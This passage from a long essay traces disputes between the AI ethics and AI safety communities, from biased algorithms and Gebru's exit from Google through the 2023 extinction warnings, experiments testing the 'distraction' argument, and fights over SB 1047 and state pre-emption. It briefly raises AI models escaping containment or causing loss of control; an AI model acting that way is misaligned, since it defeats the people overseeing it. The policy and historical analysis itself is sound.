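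They also described a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It worked well, except that it advised doctors to send people with asthma home. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so few of them appeared in the records of people who had needed further care, and the program learned that asthma was safe. The two communities had at least some of their best cases in common. A safety researcher would find this one just as useful, because the program had learned a false pattern from seemingly good data and could have killed people.

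The science writer Robert Hart answered Crawford and other critics in a 2017 Undark article, *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half*. He accepted that distraction was a legitimate worry but objected that the critics had offered no evidence of it. He thought that concern about superintelligence had more likely brought attention and money to present problems too, and cited a $13 million research centre at Cambridge whose funding came largely through the work of Price's existential risk centre. One grant can't establish that general claim, so both sides were guessing in 2017. Researchers only later tested the distraction argument with experiments.

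### A conference and a dismissal

The fairness workshops grew into the FAccT conference, which first met in New York in February 2018. One of its first papers came from Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist. They tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and was never above 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

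Buolamwini's *When the robot doesn't see dark skin* (New York Times, 2018) told a robot story in which the danger was a machine's failure to detect the person in front of it. She recalled programming a robot as a student that could not detect her face, so she had to use her white roommate's face to finish the assignment. Later, she wore a white mask to get another system to detect her.

Gebru later helped lead a Google team that studied AI ethics. In 2020 she wrote a paper about large language models with several others, including the linguist Emily Bender, who has since objected to calling the dispute with AI safety a "schism". They warned about the energy the models use, the prejudices in text collected from the internet, and the risk that readers would take fluent writing as a sign of understanding. They called such a model a "stochastic parrot", an image very unlike HAL, because it strings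 likely words together without regard to meaning.

Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. She asked for conditions, including an explanation of who had reviewed the paper, and said she would otherwise arrange a date to leave. In December Google announced that it had accepted her resignation, but Gebru says the company fired her. A senior manager said the paper had ignored relevant research. Thousands of people signed a letter of protest. The paper appeared at the fairness conference the following March.

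Gebru's dispute was with her employer, and no one has shown that AI safety researchers had any part in it, but it affected how the two communities saw each other afterwards. Bristow and colleagues report a complaint from the ethics side that companies punished people for raising concerns about bias, then invested in the concerns of AI safety or voiced support for them without acting on it. Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute a year after leaving, so that she and her colleagues could work without needing a technology company's permission.

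### The argument about ideology

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who had once belonged to the movement they were criticising, later traced the trouble with AI safety to its origins. They used the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Their main paper, *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), connects the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do more or less anything a person can, to the eugenics of the early twentieth century. They argued that in both cases a small group decides what a better humanity would look like and treats other people's interests as secondary. They also argued on engineering grounds that nobody can properly test a machine that has no defined purpose, and that developers should build systems for specific tasks.

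Part of the history Gebru and Torres give is well supported. Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued on the Extropians' mailing list before LessWrong existed, and at least one member also went from the list into safety research. The connection to eugenics is harder to assess. Some early transhumanists certainly had eugenic ideas, but a belief can have disreputable origins and still be true. Gebru and Torres have a stronger case when they use the history to explain priorities, such as why people who count trillions of future lives might care less about a biased risk score.

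People from the movements replied that the account was unfair. Bristow and colleagues summarise two of their objections: that the acronym lumps together distinct ideas, and that trying to prevent a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people doing it believe. James Hughes, the transhumanist who had called for a basic income in 2003, wrote a reply with Eli Sennesh in 2023. They compared the TESCREAL account to a conspiracy theory and pointed to a long left-wing tradition within transhumanism, to which Hughes himself belongs. But that objection does less to answer Gebru and Torres's point about influence, because egalitarians like Hughes did not found or fund most AI safety organisations.

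This account is hostile to AI safety, but it gives Hollywood almost no role. Gebru and Torres attributed AI safety to a set of small intellectual movements and the wealthy donors who supported them. If they are right, popular films were a minor influence on it.

### A foil, but probably not a cause

Writers in AI ethics publicly contrasted their own concerns with the rogue-machine story. Crawford did so in the first lines of her essay, and again when writing with Calo. Birhane and colleagues did so in an academic paper, warning that ethics can drift towards hypothetical questions such as "threats from super-intelligence" and neglect people whom existing systems already harm. They blamed this drift on the habits of Western moral philosophy and did not mention films.

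The AI ethics researchers who criticized robot stories were at least as critical of their own field. They examined 526 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and found that most gave only shallow attention to the groups that AI harms. They also objected to colleagues who treat fairness as a formula, because statistics can obscure the people they describe. Their dislike of abstraction was therefore much broader than a reaction to robot stories, and they would have had plenty to criticize even if Bostrom had never written a book.

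AI ethics would probably have formed without the rogue-machine story. Sweeney's study came out before *Superintelligence* and Musk's remark about the demon, and Friedman and Nissenbaum's article is almost twenty years older than either. The reporters who investigated the risk score could do so with court records and a spreadsheet. Civil rights law already gave researchers a definition of discrimination and a way to argue about it in court. The rogue-machine story is older than all of this, so dates alone can't exclude some influence, but no founder of the fairness conference seems to have given it as a reason for starting the conference. Veruggio and the organisers of the machine ethics symposium did write that they were responding to fear of robots, but they started a different field from the one that took the name AI ethics.

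The contrast probably mattered more for how AI ethics presented itself. It gave journalists a quarrel to report and encouraged readers to think that anyone who worried about superintelligence did not care about discrimination. That was untrue of many people, and the belief made later cooperation harder.

### What happened to job loss

Veruggio had put employment first on his list in 2005. Eleven years later, Crawford and Calo mentioned it once, as one of several possible effects of driverless cars. Crawford's essay does name the workplace, but as a place where machines make inequality worse. She also co-wrote the 2016 *AI Now Report*, which had labour as one of its four themes. In most of the field, though, research on work came to mean studying how software hires, watches and manages workers and job applicants.

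This followed from the field's methods. A researcher can compare how a program treats two applicants and find a victim, a responsible company and a law that applies. If a warehouse replaces all its workers with machines, the company may have treated them equally and broken no law. Economists such as Carl Benedikt Frey were already studying that possibility, and safety researchers, like ethics researchers, had left it to them. When Birhane and colleagues list "job loss" among the harms of AI, they mean a person losing work because an algorithm made a mistake, not because a machine does the job well.

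## The extinction warnings of 2023 and the claim that they distract from present harms

By 2023, most AI ethics researchers had left mass unemployment to economists and runaway machines to AI safety researchers. That March, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) raised both subjects. It was dated eight days after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange this quickly.

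The letter bases its case for a pause on four questions. Should people let machines flood their information channels with propaganda and untruth? Should they automate away all the jobs, "including the fulfilling ones"? Should they develop nonhuman minds that might outnumber, outsmart and replace them? Should they risk losing control of civilisation? The second question is the job-loss story, and the last two are the rogue-machine story. The inequality story is almost absent. The letter never mentions discrimination, and comes closest to inequality when it says such decisions must not fall to "unelected tech leaders".

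The proposed remedies were much broader than the fears, and someone who cared only about biased hiring software could have supported most of them. They included regulators dedicated to AI, oversight of large computing resources, watermarks on synthetic media, independent audits, legal liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption.

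Elon Musk's signature got much of the press coverage, but people from several sides of the earlier arguments also signed. They included Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, who had founded the Cambridge centre on existential risk, and Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics. Bart Selman, whose 2009 panel had wanted to tell the public that losing control of AI was unlikely, also signed, as did Michael Osborne, whose work on automation had produced the 47% figure.

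### What the signatories believed

For a course paper titled *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) emailed 143 early signatories to ask why they had signed. They received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people.

Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" but valued the letter as the first public statement from many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. The neuroethicist Peter Reiner thought it would make it easier for companies to justify being cautious. Winfield wanted regulators to act because he thought a thousand signatures alone would change nothing.

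They worried mostly about systems that already existed. They talked about convincing falsehoods, better phishing emails, lonely people growing attached to chatbots, weapons, lost jobs and the concentration of power. Many complained that companies were selling products whose workings nobody understood, which Winfield called "just bad engineering".

Andrew Barto, who helped found reinforcement learning (training machines through rewards), cited Norbert Wiener to explain the danger of badly stated goals, as he had in his textbook. This is good evidence that people who design learning machines were still using Wiener's warning.

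Struckman and Kupiec's sample shows that a signature was poor evidence that someone feared extinction, though it can't establish what share of all signatories did. Only about a quarter of the people they approached contributed, and the two students had deliberately added extra signatories from their own university to the sample. The Future of Life Institute (2023) itself accepted that not all signatories fully agreed with it, and admitted that pranksters had added false names before the launch.

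### The reply from the authors of "Stochastic Parrots"

The letter's first footnote, on the risks of AI, cites the "Stochastic Parrots" paper that had led to Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell objected to the letter at the end of March.

They agreed with some of the recommendations, including watermarks, which they had proposed themselves. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. The summary of the *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's institute, DAIR, attributes the harms of AI to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". It calls for regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

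So the two groups shared some remedies but disagreed about the cause. People can often form a policy coalition on those terms, but the four authors thought the letter's language was itself harmful. They argued that talk of powerful digital minds makes people trust a chatbot's answers too much and shifts responsibility from the builders to the machine. If that is right, a critic who signed the letter to support watermarking would have made the underlying problem worse.

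Critics also distrusted the people behind the letter. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters, and that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute. In Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, Émile Torres argued that longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, had promoted artificial general intelligence as humanity's saviour and then panicked when companies started to build it.

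None of these objections depends on Hollywood films. The *Popular Science* reporter introduced that comparison by writing that some of the letter's supporters feared sentient systems like those in *The Matrix* and *The Terminator*. Yet the institute had written in 2022 that the danger came from AI's competence, not from "potential malevolence or consciousness". Journalists had also brought Hollywood films into their coverage of Price's centre eleven years earlier.

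### One sentence about extinction

In early May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google to talk freely about the dangers of AI. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, responded by urging readers to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science". They wrote that experts had warned for years about risks that AI poses now, not in a science fiction future. Their response was a plain example of boundary work because it treated present risks as a scientific subject and future ones as outside science.

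The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its own one-sentence warning on 30 May. The signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. Writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories. They included Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but nobody from Meta's leadership.

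The Center for AI Safety deliberately kept its *Statement on AI Risk* short. According to the preamble, people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short text would make it easier for them to see how many experts shared that concern. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called the signatories a "historic coalition" and added that the harms people already suffered were crucial too.

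The sentence doesn't mention those harms. It leaves out jobs, propaganda and unelected technology leaders, all of which appear in the March letter. It states the danger and implies who the victim would be, but it doesn't identify a culprit or propose a law. This probably helps explain why the executives could sign it. The March letter had called for companies to stop what they were doing, while the May sentence made no specific demand of them. That also gave critics a reason to ask what the executives were gaining from the warning.

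*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the next day on the machine-learning site *fast.ai*, put that question most sharply. It argued that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. This is a strong challenge to a chief executive who signs such a statement and then goes back to training a larger model. It is weaker against a professor with no data centre, or anyone who expected the danger to come several model generations later.

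### *Nature*'s editorial and Price's answer

In June, the *Nature* editorial "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" compared warnings of extinction to "a magician's sleight of hand" that draws attention away from the real issues. It argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. It also argued that the image feeds an arms race between nations and lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

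Huw Price (2023) replied in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the editors had ignored a basic rule of safety. He argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main example was the explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail, and managers overruled them. NASA's management had aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100.

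Price suggested commercial aviation as a crude comparison for AI. There are about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights. He thought any higher risk would certainly be unacceptable for a technology that could wipe out the species. In his view, *Nature* could not possibly be that sure that the computer scientist Stuart Russell and his colleagues were wrong, so he found its dismissal "little short of reckless".

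He admits the obvious difficulty with his rule, that anyone can demand attention by inventing a terrible enough disaster. Price answers that the probabilities experts gave for AI were very far from tiny. This puts him in a better position than Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did a similar calculation in 2001 with a number he had no way to measure.

But the rule is about whether to take a danger seriously, not how a government should divide its time between that danger and the harms already happening. It also doesn't contradict the editors' claim about how the warnings affect regulation, because a warning can be correct and still have bad side effects. Price proposed dealing with short-term and long-term risks together, and he called the recent polarisation itself a distraction.

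### Who was at Bletchley Park

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, held an AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where I. J. Good had broken codes during the Second World War. Forrester's *The UK AI Safety Summit* (2023) reports that about 150 people from governments, industry and universities attended.

More than 100 organisations sent Sunak an open letter two days before the summit opened. They protested that the summit had pushed aside the workers and communities that AI affects most, according to Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023). Connected by Data, a campaign group, organised the letter with the Open Rights Group and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), Britain's main union federation. The signatories included the American union federation AFL-CIO, according to the TUC, and Amnesty International and the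 Alan Turing Institute, according to the British Safety Council.

Critics of the summit complained that it was "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks, in words that UNI Global Union reproduced, and that the companies that built the AI systems were now helping to shape the rules. Three of the four roundtable discussions on risk were on subjects related to extinction or loss of control, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights, fairness and equality. The organisers had explained beforehand that they did not mean to play down bias or job losses, but thought that existing international processes and national governments could handle them better.

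The complaint about the guest list would have been just as valid if the summit had been about discrimination and Sunak had still invited mainly technology companies. In the Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*, Kate Bell of the TUC objected that only "tech bros and politicians" would get to shape the future of AI. She was worried about software that already influenced how people worked and whom companies hired and fired. Unions had brought the job-loss story to Congress in 1955, but by 2023 the TUC was describing work largely in terms of the inequality story.

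### The argument in steps

Kate Crawford called the fear of superintelligence a distraction in 2016, and some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* shared that view. One said that the wonderful stories in books by Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark make the subject very easy to talk about, but that this does not make it the greatest risk. The argument became widespread in 2023. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, called the extinction warnings a "ghost story". Alex Hanna and Bender wrote in *Scientific American* that the real threat was wrongful arrests, surveillance and wage theft by software, not "end-of-days hype". The AI Now Institute argued that excitement about AI, like fear of it, drew attention away from the few companies that controlled large models.

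The argument needs three premises:

1. Warnings about extinction make people and institutions pay more attention to a possible future catastrophe.
2. Attention, money and political time are limited, so present harms get less of them than they would have got without the warnings.
3. The loss to people who suffer present harms outweighs whatever the warnings achieve.

The conclusion is that the warnings do more harm than good.

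Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The second is a claim about cause and effect that evidence can test. The third is where people's disagreement about AI matters, because someone who thinks extinction is fairly likely will accept a large loss elsewhere to prevent it.

The wording of that second premise matters because work on algorithmic bias could get more money every year and still get less than it would have without the warnings. But limited attention does not by itself establish the premise, since a frightening story about AI might draw readers away from sport or the weather and leave them more interested in AI in general. Brauner and Chan's *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in August 2023, argued from the safety side that dealing with AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction. If so, some of the same money would serve both purposes.

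### What the headlines did to 10,800 people

The best test of the premise on individuals is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The two political scientists, from the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024. They recruited different people for each: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

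They assigned people to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and the control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone between newspapers would not affect the answers.

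Everyone then rated several outcomes. In the first experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each one. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed up two things, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In the third, they asked all three questions. The table gives the average effect of reading the existential headlines, compared with reading nothing. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

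| What people rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28* (5-point scale) | not asked | +0.25* (5-point), +0.31 (10-point) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18* (5-point) | not asked | +0.12 (5-point), +0.14 (10-point) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | not asked | +0.36 (10-point) | +0.07 (10-point) |
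| Impact of immediate harm | not asked | −0.42 (10-point) | +0.11 (10-point) |

People who had read headlines about extinction took the risk more seriously. They did not consistently care less about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they worried about them slightly more. In all groups, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Decades of films about rogue machines had apparently not made such machines their greatest worry. Their main concerns included bias, misinformation and job losses.

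The second experiment gave some support to the claim of distraction. People who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, though after the correction this just missed significance (adjusted *P* = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The larger third experiment did not repeat the result. It found a rise of 0.11 points, and its reported *P* value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points, which makes a true drop of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. Only the second experiment had British participants, so the countries may differ, but chance is at least as good an explanation because the researchers tested 69 hypotheses.

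The design has limits that affect the distraction argument. Participants read five headlines once and answered immediately, whereas the public heard the warnings for months in 2023. The rating scales did not make participants choose between risks, so someone could give both extinction and discrimination an 8. Hoes and Gilardi also collected rankings and asked people about signing a petition, but they based their published test of the distraction argument on the ratings.

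Their title is therefore a little stronger than their result, which they describe more carefully in the text as a lack of consistent evidence that the warnings distract. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes limited the claim to what is "not automatically occurring". That seems right. The experiments are good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction stops people from thinking about discrimination.

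### Searches, followers and grants

Public attention is harder to study because researchers can't randomly assign countries to hear extinction warnings. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) relies largely on a comparison that someone who worked in AI governance posted on an online forum in late 2023. That person admitted to being closer to the safety side.

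The comparison covered Google searches before, during and after the wave of warnings in the spring of 2023. Searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" were higher afterwards, and most of the prominent critics and ethics organisations attracted at least as much interest as before. Whittaker, Bender and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gained Twitter followers in sudden jumps at about the time the warnings spread. Critics may well benefit from such warnings if reporters ask them to respond to each one.

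ChatGPT was making people curious about AI in general, so rising searches alone can't show whether the extinction warnings distracted from present harms. The forum analysis therefore used a statistical model to separate interest in extinction from interest in AI generally. Most estimated effects were close to zero. When interest in extinction rose by one standard deviation (a measure of its usual variation), interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, Joy Buolamwini's organisation, rose by 0.3 of a standard deviation, and interest in copyright fell by the same amount. Interest in "AI ethics" as a search term also fell slightly, by about 0.1. This drop supports the critics, although the text of the analysis listed only copyright as a possible exception.

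It would not be reasonable to put much weight on any of these estimates.

 

The model is based on the assumption that nothing outside it affected both kinds of interest, which is hard to believe of a spring with several new AI products and a news story every few days. "Copyright" also covers much that has nothing to do with AI.

Grants are a more solid measure because they show what organisations had to spend. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 (about $114,000 a year) and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023 (about $443,000 a year). Its support for Gebru's institute rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year between the same dates. On 1 November, the first day of the Bletchley summit, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

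These figures count against the most alarming version of the argument, in which ethics organisations lose their funding, but they are little help in judging the milder version. Foundations often decide on grants many months ahead, so grants announced in August 2023 may reflect what funders thought in 2022. Ford was also already committed to this kind of work. A better test would be a donor who was new to AI in 2023 and read about extinction before reading about risk scores, but the comparison includes none.

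### Summits, budgets and laws

This evidence doesn't settle whether the extinction warnings distracted governments. A survey participant can worry about many risks at once, but a government has a fixed number of officials who understand AI, and a two-day summit has a fixed number of sessions. Even if the public kept worrying more about discrimination than about extinction, as in the Zurich experiments, a prime minister could give most of a summit to extinction risk because a few famous scientists and executives had argued for doing so in person.

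The Bletchley summit is the critics' best case, because its agenda clearly tilted toward catastrophic risks, which took up three of the four risk roundtables, and the unions and rights groups had asked for a different event. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally focus on global problems, just as climate summits deal more with warming than with local air pollution. The analogy is only partly convincing, because present harms can cross borders too, as when companies sell hiring software abroad.

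A better defence is that without the extinction warnings there would probably have been no Bletchley summit, and so no session on fairness there. The summit set back work on present harms only if the officials who organised it would otherwise have done more to address them. That is possible, but nobody has shown it.

Laws give the critics less support. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, the day the civil-society groups published their letter. It covered bias, fraud, privacy and the displacement of workers as well as the dangers of the most powerful models, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and transparency, though introducing a bill takes far less effort than passing one. Swoboda and colleagues add that California's governor later signed several laws against deepfakes and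 vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks. The veto shows that warnings of catastrophe did not always win, but it does not show whether they drew attention away from present harms.

There is very little evidence about budgets. Governments used the summit to promote new AI safety institutes, which cost money. To prove or disprove crowding out, critics and defenders would need records showing whether a government moved funds or staff intended for work such as enforcing discrimination law. Both sides have argued mostly from agendas, guest lists and the contents of laws.

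Swoboda and colleagues give the most systematic rebuttal of the distraction argument. They break it into four supposed effects of talk about extinction, and for each they ask whether the effect exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would distract from present harms.

- More hype and investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains this more simply.
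- Executives dominate policy discussions. They often do, but executives in the tobacco and energy industries did so as well, usually by playing risks down.
- Companies steer the conversation towards the future. Google publicly called its image generator's biased results "unacceptable" and took the feature offline, which suggests that present harms worry companies too.
- Politicians legislate for the future. The American examples mostly point the other way.

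They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, but concede that the warnings could cause some distraction. For instance, a regulator focused on present harms might make companies remove biased material from their training data, while one focused on extinction might think that a waste of effort.

Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. That is no reason to reject the paper's reasoning, but its standard of proof is uneven. Critics have to show that talk of extinction caused each effect, while the rebuttal relies on a forum analysis that can't establish causes either. The second point on the list also misses part of the complaint at Bletchley. A summit about systems that only a few companies can build gives those companies a particularly good claim to take part, even if executives have always had influence.

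Later events suggest that if the extinction warnings of 2023 did dominate international summits, they did so for little more than a year. Brookings, a Washington think tank, noted with approval that governments had moved away from existential risk by the Paris summit of 2025. A House of Lords committee also warned that exaggerated fears for humanity's existence must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyber attacks and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. That article objects to both sides, because neither talk of extinction nor the usual list of immediate harms describes what AI may do to people in poorer countries.

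Narayanan, who had gained many followers as a critic, publicly admitted in 2025 that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He had changed his mind more than a year before the Zurich paper came out. He distinguished the effect of distraction on individual opinions from its effect on the groups that lobby governments, and thought neither fear had come true. He wrote that since Biden's order the ethics and safety camps had often benefited from each other's work, although they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

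Bender was still making the distraction argument in May 2026, when she told the BBC that AI companies' warnings about their own products were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026). She accused the companies of drawing attention elsewhere while they damaged the environment and exploited workers. This version of the argument is about the companies' intentions, which a survey of newspaper readers can't test.

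## Coalitions over AI law from 2024 to 2026

From 2024 to 2026, unions, safety groups, consumer advocates and conservative populists repeatedly took the same side in American fights over AI law. They were an even odder mix than the labour and civil rights leaders who had asked for a guaranteed income in 1964. People who feared extinction and people who fought discrimination often needed the same votes in legislatures, even though they were seen as rivals for attention in the dispute over distraction.

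### SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the California bill SB 1047. It covered AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, hire outside auditors and protect employees who reported dangers. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on essential infrastructure.

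The bill's three sponsors had different histories. One was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the one-sentence warning about extinction. Economic Security California Action campaigned for guaranteed incomes and against monopolies, and was particularly interested in a clause to create a public computing cluster for researchers and small companies. Encode Justice was a youth group founded in 2020 by Sneha Revanur, who had learned about algorithmic bias from ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS and wanted to fight a ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with risk scores. By 2024 Encode was also campaigning on catastrophic risk, so at least one organisation that began with the standard example of algorithmic bias had taken up the concerns of AI safety.

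Two large unions, SAG-AFTRA and SEIU, also backed the bill. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, had gone on strike for 118 days in 2023, partly over studios' use of AI to copy performers' faces and voices. SEIU represents care workers, cleaners and other service staff. Safety researchers had spent a decade avoiding Hollywood's images, but more than 125 people in film and television then asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill. They included well-known figures such as J. J. Abrams, an executive producer of the robot-revolt series *Westworld*.

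SB 1047 would not have stopped a studio from copying an actor or a hospital from replacing a cleaner. SAG-AFTRA got laws on digital copies through separate bills that Newsom signed that September. Its members therefore had little to gain at work from SB 1047. They probably supported it because they distrusted the same companies or had come to believe the warnings, though their support alone doesn't show which.

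OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did many investors and several prominent AI researchers. Yann LeCun of Meta thought it rested on an imaginary existential risk. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University argued that it would burden universities and open-source developers, and complained that it did nothing about bias or deepfakes. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from Silicon Valley, made the same complaint and said the bill also neglected the displacement of workers. The distraction argument had started as a criticism of powerful technology companies, but people who agreed with those companies about this bill were now using it.

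In March 2024 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that safety is not a property of a model. A model that writes a convincing email has no information about whether the sender is a marketing department or a fraudster, so safeguards have to be placed where people use the system. This is a serious objection to regulating models by how much computing they took to train. It is weaker for dangers that come mostly from what a model can do, such as escaping the system meant to contain it.

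Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, an objection an AI ethics researcher might have made in similar terms. He had also heard a great deal from the companies, and his veto message is weak evidence of his real reasons. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that gave the safety groups part of what they wanted by making the largest developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Within weeks he vetoed a bill to limit how employers use software to discipline and dismiss people, which was the unions' main demand about automated management.

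### Ten years without state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. This was federal pre-emption, in which national law overrides state law, but Congress offered no national AI law to replace the state laws. The clause covered AI models, AI systems and "automated decision systems". It therefore threatened both audits of hiring software and any successor to SB 1047, and it probably did more than any conference had to bring the AI ethics and AI safety communities together.

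Forty state attorneys general from both parties, 17 Republican governors and 141 organisations objected to the ban. The organisations included the Economic Policy Institute, the Southern Poverty Law Center and a union of Google employees. Opponents gave very different reasons. The attorneys general wrote mainly about scams, deepfakes and harm to consumers. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to keep her state's law against copying musicians' voices. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill without noticing the ban, said nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the ban too blunt for a technology that might change the world within two years.

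Blackburn negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz, the Republican senator leading the effort, but abandoned it when critics said its exceptions would not protect the laws she cared about. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause, which was the groups' shared goal. The opposition was less united than the margin suggests, since Cruz himself voted for removal once he had lost.

Supporters of pre-emption tried to attach it to a defence bill that autumn and failed again. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The order named Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination and said it might force models to give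 false answers. A draft leaked in November had also criticised California's law on catastrophic risk as speculative, so the administration had objected to work from both communities.

Civil-society groups continued to oppose federal pre-emption of state AI laws. The privacy group EPIC has contested every attempt since that December (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

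### The Statement on Superintelligence

Between the Senate vote and the executive order, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, a more ambitious goal than defending state laws. Its 30-word *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025, would keep the ban in place until there is broad scientific consensus that the work can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

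The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers in the world; Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist; the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser; a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; a Vatican adviser on AI; and Prince Harry and his wife, Meghan. Many thousands of less famous people also signed. No head of a leading AI company did, although several had signed the 2023 extinction statement, which did not commit them to any action.

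A short preamble lists concerns ranging from "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment" through losses of freedom, dignity and control to extinction. A trade unionist and a philosopher of existential risk could each find a familiar fear in it. Signatories didn't have to accept the whole list, so their signatures show that they supported the ban but very little about which concerns they shared.

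The statement has not led to a ban. Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, dismissed it as too vague to turn into policy. He had a point, because a government would need to decide which experiments count as developing superintelligence, who would inspect them, and what to do about other countries. In 2003, Yudkowsky had challenged Bill Hibbard to write down one enforceable rule. Campaigners who put off writing such a rule could get both Bannon and Rice to sign, but they would probably lose some signatories if they wrote one.

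### Ceilings and floors

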